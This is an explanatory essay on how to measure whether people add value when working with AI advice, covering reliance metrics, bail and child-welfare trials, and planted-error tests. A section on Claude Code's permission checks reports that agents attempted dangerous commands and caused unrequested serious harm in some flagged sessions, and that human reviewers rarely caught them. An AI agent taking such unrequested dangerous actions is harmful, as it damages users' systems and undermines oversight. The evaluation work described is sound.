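| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 660 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

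The dominance labels are confusing. When the inspector replaces a wrong answer with the AI's correct one, the label is "beneficial over-reliance", although most people would call it taking good advice. Anyone comparing over-reliance figures from two studies should first check which view each study uses.

The appropriateness view also has a stricter reading. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the framework defines reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The inspector would fail this test, since 83.7% is below 85%.

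Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance. This omission is serious when a study tests a remedy for over-reliance, because a warning message that made people reject all of the AI's advice would cut over-reliance to zero but also make them reject correct advice.

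Seven studies reported that remedies improved appropriate reliance, five reported that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect. It is hard to tell what these results imply for workplaces, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. An inspector with fifteen years' experience may respond quite differently from a novice when the AI's answer differs from their own.

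### What clinicians did with an AI's advice

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies. It reports a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four samples it describes add up to 314 people. In each study, clinicians judged past cases in an online questionnaire, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. The AI was simulated in three of the studies. In the largest study, 274 people assessed endoscopy videos, while the X-ray study had seven orthopaedists and 12 images, for a total of 84 decisions.

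Campagner and colleagues define influence as the AI's capacity to change a person's mind or confidence. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the final decision and the AI's output, minus the chance-corrected agreement between the *initial* judgement and that output. For the weld inspector, chance agreement is 50% if "defective" and "sound" are equally common answers. Her initial agreement of 72% is then 0.44 of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and her final agreement of 86.1% is 0.72 of the way, so the index is 0.28.

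| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Cases in which clinicians changed their answer | 6% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Odds of a right answer with AI, relative to without | 1.06 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| Self-anchoring | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

The MRI and X-ray studies found about the same level of agreement with the AI, but the orthopaedists changed their answers four times as often as the radiologists. The orthopaedists' odds of being right doubled, while the radiologists' odds barely changed. The radiologists agreed with the AI mainly because both were usually right. They scored 79% unaided and the AI scored 80%. Two judges with those scores who made errors independently would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no cases without seeing each other's answers.

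The self-anchoring figure compares two of the eight sequences in the table: keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, and correcting a wrong answer after right advice. Campagner and colleagues divide the odds of the first by the odds of the second, calculating both over all cases. The inspector's value is (76/924) / (114/886), or 0.64. A value well above 1, such as the radiologists' 6.94, means that people mostly ignored advice that would have corrected them.

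Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios to the pair of measures by Schemmer and colleagues, partly because an odds ratio uses the whole sample and so may give steadier estimates. Judging from the inspector's log, the gain seems small. Her 0.64 is close to 76/114, or 0.67, so nearly all the information still comes from the same 190 cases.

Studies also use different denominators. The measure in the second row of the table divides changes by all cases, which would turn the inspector's 50.4% into 14.1%.

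The influence index rises whenever people move towards the AI, even if this makes them less accurate. The inspector would still score 0.28 if her switches had lowered her accuracy to 71.1%. The MRI value of zero is also odd, because every subgroup of radiologists that Campagner and colleagues report separately has a positive value, between 0.03 and 0.18. It is safer to say that the AI had little influence on the radiologists than that it had none.

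They also combine appropriate reliance into a single score, which runs from 0.28 for MRI to 0.52 for ECG. This score is difficult to interpret because, when a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises afterwards. A radiologist who is right and starts at 6 on the six-point confidence scale cannot report higher confidence, so her case cannot count as appropriate.

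The subgroup results are more useful, though tentative. Radiologists with low initial confidence who saw only the AI's diagnosis changed their answer in about 10% of cases, always for the better. Among unsure radiologists who also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI's diagnosis, changes for the worse outnumbered changes for the better. Because the study had only 12 radiologists, these results justify looking at unsure people separately but don't yet justify removing the heat maps.

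### Judging reliance by what the person could know

All the reliance measures described so far depend on who turned out to be right. Suppose the inspector disagrees with the AI about a weld but is unsure, and she knows that the AI is right in five out of six such cases. She follows the AI, and this time it is wrong. An outcome-based measure counts this as over-reliance, but she made the right choice with the information she had, and she should do the same next time.

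Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to outcome-based measures for this reason. They argue that the usual definition mixes up estimating how likely the AI is to be right with deciding what to do given that estimate. They also describe a contradiction in published experiments. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to be relying on it too little, yet researchers who apply the usual definition often attribute most of the loss to over-reliance. The inspector's 58% and 8.9% show the same contradiction.

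Guo and colleagues replace hindsight with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees exactly what the person sees, and who chooses between the person's initial judgement and the AI's output. They define four quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the probability of following the AI when the two disagree. For the inspector it is the switch rate, 50.4%.
- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. Here it is 850 right answers.
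- The *benchmark* is the best expected score for someone who uses the information in each case.
- The *appropriate reliance level* is how often the rational decision-maker follows the AI when the two disagree.

The benchmark depends on what the inspector could know. Suppose she also recorded whether she felt sure of her initial judgement, and the 280 disagreements divide like this:

| | Cases | Inspector right | AI right |
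|---|---|---|---|
| She felt sure | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| She felt unsure | 180 | 30 | 150 |

The best rule is to keep her answer when she is sure and follow the AI otherwise. This gives 660 + 60 + 150 = 870 right answers, or 87.0%. The appropriate reliance level is 180/280, or 64%, compared with her actual 50.4%.

In hindsight, she mishandled 103 disagreements and could have scored 940. Even the best rule would leave 70 of those losses, because nothing in her log distinguished those cases in advance. It is fair to hold her responsible only for the other 33.

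If the inspector followed the best rule available to her, her relative AI reliance would rise from 60% to 79%, but her relative self-reliance would fall from 70% to 67%. A manager who set her a target of 75% for relative self-reliance could therefore be pushing her away from that rule.

### Where the 33 cases went

The inspector could have lost the 33 cases by following the AI too rarely or by following it on the wrong welds. To separate these causes, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could reach by following the AI as often as the person did.

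1. The inspector followed the AI in 141 disagreements. The best places to do so are among the 180 cases where she was unsure.
2. The AI is right in five-sixths of those, so following it 141 times gives 117.5 right answers on average.
3. In the other 39 unsure cases she keeps her own answer and is right one time in six, which gives 6.5.
4. She keeps her answer in the 100 sure cases and gets 60 right.
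5. Adding the 660 cases in which both were right gives 844.

The drop from 870 to 844 is the *reliance loss*, the 26 cases she lost by following the AI too rarely. The drop from 844 to her actual 837 is the *discrimination loss*, the 7 she lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 20 cases here, to get 1.30 and 0.35. A reliance loss above 1 means she lost more by following the AI too rarely than she could have gained by combining her judgement with the AI's.

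The two losses need different remedies. The inspector chooses fairly well when to follow the AI, but she overrides it too often when she has little evidence. Showing her that she is right in only one in six of those disagreements might be enough. If the figures were reversed, she would need help telling good outputs from bad ones, and a general talk about the AI's accuracy would help little. Guo and colleagues concede that in practice a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

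This method also weights each mistake by how much it reduces expected accuracy. The inspector loses two-thirds of a right answer on average when she overrides the AI while unsure, but only a fifth when she follows it while sure. An evaluator can also give different outcomes different values. If a cracked weld that reaches a customer is fifty times worse than a needless repair, the best rule may be to reject any weld that either she or the AI considers defective.

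Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments. In one by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by also using their own judgement. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The re-analysis found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance by almost nothing. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

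In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

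These divisions depend on how finely the analyst describes what people could know. If the analyst treats each of 1,000 different photographs as its own kind of evidence, the imaginary decision-maker effectively knows every answer in advance, so the benchmark again relies on hindsight. The inspector would then lose 49 cases to too little reliance and 54 to poor discrimination, instead of 26 and 7. Guo and colleagues treat this fine-grained calculation as an upper limit and get a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main re-analyses use the upper limit, which can make discrimination look worse than it is, though they report that grouping the cases led to the same conclusions.

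A cautious evaluator would calculate both limits. For the inspector, the best achievable score is between 87.0% and 94.0%. A log that also recorded several grades of confidence and the AI's own confidence would narrow this range.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The inspector faces a version of an older philosophical problem about what people should do with their own reasons when someone better informed disagrees with them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends the pre-emption view, which holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces the person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. For example, a walker who takes a botanist's word for the name of a flower should stop counting her own hunch about the petals. On the rival total-evidence view, the walker should treat the botanist's word as strong evidence but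 consider it together with whatever else she knows.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI systems that outperform their users. The main argument for pre-emption is that if the other party has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own judgement will tend to make the answer worse. The inspector's log supports this, since she scored 83.7% by combining her judgement with the AI's and would have scored 85% by always deferring to it.

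However, she would do better than always deferring if she kept her own answer only when she is sure. This policy scores 87.0% on the logged cases, because her judgement then carries information that the AI's output lacks. It beats deference only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements in which she is sure, and she is right in 60 out of 100. If she were right in only 45, she should defer every time, even when sure.

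Her own judgement is valuable even when she ought to follow the AI. If she ignored it, she would have to give every AI output the same 85% chance of being right. Using it, she can be 92% confident in the output when she and the AI agree (660 of 720) and only 68% confident when they disagree (190 of 280). That difference could determine which welds she sends for a second test. This seems to me the strongest point for the total-evidence view, since it holds even for a person who should never overrule the AI.

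Lange favours the total-evidence view for other reasons. AI systems show few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that help people notice when an expert is failing, so users may come to think these systems are infallible. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts an AI's unexplained diagnosis gets no new reasons to replace them. People who stop using their expertise may also lose it.

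His practical rule is to defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Because this rule makes deference the default, it is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. It would also work badly in some of the inspector's cases. If she is sure because she felt a ridge that the photograph doesn't show, the last condition applies and she can keep her answer. If she is sure only because the weld looks wrong to her, none of the conditions clearly applies, so under the rule she should defer. But in the log, she does better by keeping her answer whenever she is sure, no matter why.

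A defender of pre-emption could reply that the inspector is still deferring when she follows her rule, but to a track record that covers both her and the AI. She isn't weighing her reasons for each weld, and if she tried, she might fall back to 83.7%. This reply has some force, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the authority's answer should always replace one's own. The resulting position is close to the one in *To preempt or not to preempt*, that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

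*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI can be an authority. It argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate they are, and that people have no duty to rely on them. This may affect whether anyone can blame the inspector for overruling the AI, but it doesn't change which policy gets more welds right.

A software update can change the best policy. Suppose a new version of the AI gets 25 of the 60 cases right in which the inspector was sure and correct and the old version was wrong, and is otherwise unchanged. She and the AI now agree on those 25, which leaves 75 disagreements in which she feels sure. She is right in only 35 of them, so she should now follow the AI even when she is sure. Nobody could discover this unless she kept recording her initial judgement.

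## Testing in live use whether the person adds anything

The weld inspector's log was unusually complete, with an initial judgement and a known right answer for every weld. Most organisations have neither, so they can't tell from their logs whether the person improves on the AI or vice versa.

### What a log cannot show

A log doesn't record what would have happened under a different arrangement. Suppose a hospital's records show that doctors using an AI reach the right diagnosis in 90% of cases. The doctors might have managed 92% without the AI, or the AI might have managed 95% without the doctors. Figures from the year before the hospital adopted the AI are a poor guide to how the doctors would do without it now, because patients, staff and procedures change too. A doctor's initial judgement, recorded before she sees the AI's answer, is also an imperfect guide. She may think less hard because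 she knows the answer is coming, and so judge worse than she would if she worked alone.

In many jobs, people also see the outcomes of only some decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he comes back, but if the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns whether he would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Banks have the same problem with the loans they refuse, and employers with the applicants they turn away.

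The missing outcomes can make an error rate almost meaningless. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the rest, and 140 of those released miss a court date. Those 140 releases were mistakes. Jailing anyone who would have come back was also a mistake, but that could be true of anywhere from none to all of the 300 in jail. The judge's error rate is therefore somewhere between 14% and 44%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

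Override rates are the easiest figures to get, but they are the weakest evidence of whether the person adds anything. An evaluator can get stronger evidence by randomising the AI's advice, planting errors in it, or studying errors that occur by accident.

### Randomising the AI's advice

In this design, the AI produces an output for every case, but a random draw determines whether the person sees it before deciding. The evaluator then compares the cases where the person saw the output with the cases where they didn't. Since only chance separates the two groups, any difference too big to be luck comes from seeing the output.

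Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or to demand cash bail. In a random half of hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. The score came with a recommendation for or against cash bail. The assessment is much simpler than today's AI systems, but the same trial design works for any system that gives advice.

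Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then analysed a slightly updated version of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The updated data included 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both favoured release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released, score recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
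| Judge set bail, score recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and score both favoured bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Seeing it therefore changed about one decision in 18. A log of only the cases where the judge saw the recommendation would have shown just the 75.5% agreement.

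Randomisation also gets around the missing outcomes, because it makes the two groups alike on average, including in how many people would commit no new crime if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. With the score hidden, the judge releases 740, of whom 180 commit a new crime and 560 don't. With the score shown, the judge releases 760, of whom 170 commit a new crime and 590 don't.

1. Releases that ended in a new crime fell from 180 to 170, so the judge made 10 fewer mistakes of this kind.
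2. The judge released 30 more people who stayed out of trouble.
3. Both groups contain about the same number of such people, so about 30 fewer of them had to post bail unnecessarily.
4. Total errors therefore fell by 40 per 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

Nobody knows how many unnecessary bails there were in either group, but the evaluator can still calculate the difference. (Anyone applying the method should take the formula for the third step from the 2024 version. The one that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 has a sign reversed at that point.)

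In the real data, showing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate.

### Comparing the judge with the score alone

Randomising the advice shows whether the AI adds anything to the person. An evaluator who wants to know whether the person adds anything to the AI also needs to know how the AI would have done alone. This was not observed in Dane County, because no defendant's bail was set by the score alone.

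Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results the score could have produced. When the judge and the score agree, they make the same mistakes, so only their disagreements matter for the comparison. In the group with the score hidden, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended bail. The court saw how these people behaved, which shows whether the judge or the score was right. That evidence is missing for the 89 people for whom the judge set bail when the score recommended release.

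Suppose that 137 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Using the score alone would have meant unnecessary bail for all 137. It would also have spared those among the 89 who didn't need bail, who could number from 0 to 89. So using the score alone would have led to between 48 and 137 more unnecessary bails than the judge's decisions did.

The actual calculation uses recorded outcomes and narrows the range with information about each defendant. It shows that relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail. The differences in releases that ended in misconduct were mostly not significant.

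Whether the judge does better overall than the score depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the *PNAS* version, the evidence clearly favours the judge if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The evidence is ambiguous at lower ratios and never clearly favours the score.

An evaluator can also use the same data to test a system that played no part in the trial, by running it on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and found that it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models and received only the facts that went into the score, so this result is weak evidence of what an AI could do now.

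### What the trial cost, and what it missed

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirms that the score influenced decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 58% were released without payment when the score was hidden and 45% when it was shown. But there was no significant difference in the share of defendants who committed a new crime, which was 28% when the judge saw the score and 27% when the judge did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change either.

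Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants, and bail itself seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect adviser could hardly have improved outcomes. An evaluator planning a trial should first ask how much the decision affects the outcome.

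The trial was slow, and the county did not wait for the final report before expanding its use of the score. It randomised cases for two and a half years and followed them for two more, and the report came out in January 2024. According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county would give the court the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

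The method also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. In Dane County, the prosecution and defence lawyers saw the score too. A defence lawyer who warned her client that he was rated high risk might have changed his behaviour directly.

### A trial in child protection

A larger trial in public services had better results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in a US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

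Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. Grimon and Mills took this figure from statewide hospital records. Admissions were a good outcome to use because hospitals record injured children whether or not anyone investigated the family. The agency's own records of abuse would have covered mainly the families it chose to visit.

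The workers did not get this result by copying the score, since they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to think about things it left out, such as a recent change in the family. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how well it could have done alone and, separately, whether teams should have followed it more. Both methods suggested that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have alone. This is weaker evidence than the fall in injuries because it depends on statistical modelling rather than random assignment. Grimon and Mills also point out that earlier work on the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, while about 170 workers took part in their trial.

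In medicine, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians in Kenya with and without advice from a language model, over 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made fewer clinical errors. Patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the two groups. As in Dane County, better or different decisions did not visibly change the outcomes that the researchers measured.

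### When people adapt during the trial

Randomising case by case has a serious weakness. The same person handles both groups of cases, so what she learns from the AI in one group can affect her work in the other.

Suppose a doctor gets 80% of her diagnoses right before a trial. During the trial, she sees an AI's advice on a random half of her cases. After some months, she gets 82% right with the advice but only 74% without it, because she has lost practice. The measured gain is 8 points, but she is only 2 points more accurate than she would be if her hospital had never bought the AI.

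Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some people always have the AI and some never do. Others start using it at staggered dates, and a last group stops at staggered dates. An evaluator can then make four comparisons at any given time:

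- People who have always had the AI, compared with people who never had it, show its full effect.
- People who have just started, compared with people who never had it, show its immediate effect.
- People who have always had it, compared with people who have just started, show the effect of getting used to it.
- People who have just lost it, compared with people who never had it, show what it has done to their unaided skill.

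The full effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the effect of getting used to the AI. If advice raises accuracy by 6 points on the first day but getting used to the AI lowers it by 4, the full effect is 2 points. A trial that reported only the full effect might lead a hospital to drop a good system when it should have worked on how staff use the advice as they get used to it.

This design needs many decision-makers, so a court with one judge can't use it. The AI must also stay the same throughout the trial, which is hard to ensure if its maker updates it every few weeks.

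Where the law and the stakes allow, the most direct test is to choose at random which decisions a person reviews. A bank could let its fraud software's decision stand for a random 5% of the payments that an analyst would normally review, then compare the rates of fraud losses and wrongly blocked payments in the two groups. I know of no good reason to avoid this test when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

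### Planting errors

A planted-error test measures whether people notice when the AI is wrong. The evaluator prepares errors that resemble real ones, inserts them at random points in ordinary work, and makes sure they can't take effect. The evaluator knows the right answer for each planted error, so no outcomes are missing.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind using its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code can ask the programmer for permission before it runs a command, or send each command to an automated check, a second AI model that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results for 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation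 was about.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

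The check alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%), and the check and the person together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the person adds 6. The check adds 800 to the number the person would have stopped alone.

People also did worse on the commands that the check missed, which is where they were needed. They caught 6 of these 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. People seem to have mostly noticed the commands that were easiest to recognise as dangerous, which the check also recognised. An evaluator can't see this from the two catch rates alone, so it is important to record which errors each party catches.

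Whether 6 extra catches are worth having depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, people would have to read about 1.75 million prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check would have allowed. At five seconds per prompt, that would take more than 2,400 hours. It might still be worthwhile if that command would have wiped out a company's customer records, but there are probably better ways to spend that time protecting them.

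The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though sessions that reached 50 prompts may also have had a different kind of tester, such as one who clicked through everything quickly.

The study has important limits. The testers were working on an unfamiliar project and had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. Anthropic published the figures to justify making the check the default in its own product. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and the article doesn't list them.

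The study also counts only missed errors, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. A planted-error test should report false alarms as well. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The two tests used different versions of the check, but the difference suggests that real errors can be harder to catch than planted ones. In both articles Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review changes to important live systems.

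I doubt that these limits explain away the main result. Even if programmers working on their own code caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch little more than half of them. The study doesn't show how a person would do with a few prompts a day instead of dozens in an hour.

An ordinary workplace can run a smaller version of the test, but the results will be rough. If staff catch 15 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 33% to 67%. Planting many more errors would narrow the interval but also make errors more common than usual, and people look harder when they often find errors. It is fairer to tell staff in advance that tests happen, without saying when, than to test them in secret.

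### Learning from accidental errors

Sometimes an AI system goes wrong by itself and nobody notices for months. If the organisation has kept its records, it can recalculate what the system should have displayed and check whether people followed the wrong outputs.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Hotline workers decide whether the county should investigate a family. The score uses the county's records to estimate the risk to the children on a scale from 1 to 20. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could cancel only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers saw the wrong score for some families.

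De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared families with similar displayed scores. If the workers had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated these families at the same rate whether the score was right or wrong. They did not:

- Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others.
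- Workers investigated 66% of all the families that the system marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that it had marked by mistake.
- Among families that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.

The workers did take the score into account. After the county introduced it, they investigated more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

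The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the score existed. A worker who took all of this into account would have corrected many wrong scores without needing to notice that anything was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who join after the score is introduced will do as well.

The call workers had information that the score lacked, and so did the social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills. Anthropic's testers saw only the text of a command in a project they didn't know, which probably explains much of the contrast. A person who has only the AI's output can add little except attention, which fades.

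Accidental errors are realistic and cost almost nothing to study, but the evaluator has no control over them. In Allegheny County most of the errors were small, and they didn't affect families at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues also calculated the correct scores later, from records that had sometimes changed, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation itself added information that raised a family's score, the original score would look too low, and the worker's decision to investigate would look like good judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes mattered much less than the software fault.

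To do this kind of study, an organisation has to store what the AI displayed at the time and the data behind it. If it stores only the latest version of each record, it can't reconstruct the error.

### Reading override rates

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that people reject or change. It can't show that people are supervising the AI, though nearly every system records it and many organisations cite it as evidence that they are.

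Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they override 3%. An earlier figure for approvals was 93%. Imagine two programmers who each review 1,000 commands and reject 30:

| | First programmer | Second programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad commands proposed | 30 | 200 |
| Bad commands rejected | 30 | 6 |
| Good commands rejected | 0 | 24 |
| Bad commands that run | 0 | 194 |

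The same 3% override rate can come from a programmer who has a good AI and catches every mistake it makes, or from one who has a poor AI and rejects commands at random.

The override rate mixes three unknown quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the person catches and *f* the share of right outputs that the person rejects, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

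The first programmer has *e* = 0.03, *c* = 1 and *f* = 0. The second has *e* = 0.2, *c* = 0.03 and *f* = 0.03. An evaluator can't use a single number to tell the two apart, but can estimate *c* by planting errors, and *e* and *f* by having an expert recheck a random sample of outputs.

Claude Code's users reject far more when the agent shows them a plan for a whole task, turning down 39% of plans. This suggests the same people can be critical when they have something worth reading, but it doesn't prove they review plans well. A programmer may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, and a command that lists the files in a folder usually gives her little reason to object.

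The 97% also excludes every command that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A programmer who exempts all the safe commands will have a higher override rate on the rest, even if she is no more careful than before.

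Checking what happened in real sessions provides a little more evidence. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose between manual approval and the automated check, so the two groups probably differed in tasks and habits. The figures also depend on which sessions were flagged.

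Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers. If a hospital assigns scans to radiologists at random and one of them overrides the AI in 0.1% of cases while her colleagues do so in 4%, the hospital should find out why. She may be rubber-stamping the AI's output, or her colleagues may be rejecting good advice. Setting a minimum override rate will lead to more overrides, but not necessarily of wrong outputs.

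### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, with discouraging results on average. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They distinguish *augmentation*, where the person with the AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where the two together do better than either alone.

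Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By this measure, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 on average, but fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 points and 2.3 points.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI, such as language models. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

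| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So more capable AI has not removed the shortfall. This makes sense if people still override good advice, as the weld inspector did, because those overrides lose more accuracy as the AI improves.

Part of the shortfall may come from the method. In an experiment with few participants, luck affects both the person's score and the AI's, so the higher of the two tends to be the luckier one. The combination then has to beat a standard that is slightly too high. I expect this to explain some of the 0.35 but not most of it.

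Vaccaro and colleagues also found that dividing the work, so that the person and the AI handle different parts of the task, was associated with better results by both standards. Explanations from the AI were associated with more augmentation. As expected, people gained more from the AI when it was better than they were, but that is not evidence of synergy. These associations may not be causal, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

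The results of individual experiments vary so much that no one can predict from the average how a particular arrangement will do. The social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills probably beat both standards, while the Dane County judge gained nothing measurable from the score. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

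Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI working alone. Without that score, an evaluator can see whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person was needed.

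## Tracking how trust changes with experience

People's trust in an AI system may change after a trial ends. A doctor who has used a system for two years has seen it succeed hundreds of times and may remember three bad mistakes, so she probably treats its advice differently than she did in her first week. Yet most studies measure trust only once, usually at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view.

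### How successes and failures move trust

Guo and Yang summarise the older experiments on automation. Lee and Moray (1992) found that a person's trust at one moment depends strongly on their trust the moment before. Manzey and colleagues (2012) and Yang, Wickens and Hölttä-Otto (2016) found that failures usually lowered trust more than successes raised it. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) found that trust settles as people keep working with the same system.

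Guo and Yang reused data from 39 participants in the 2017 experiment. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' camera images for threats. The drones also raised alerts, which were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After each of 100 trials, the person reported how much they trusted the drones. The session took about an hour.

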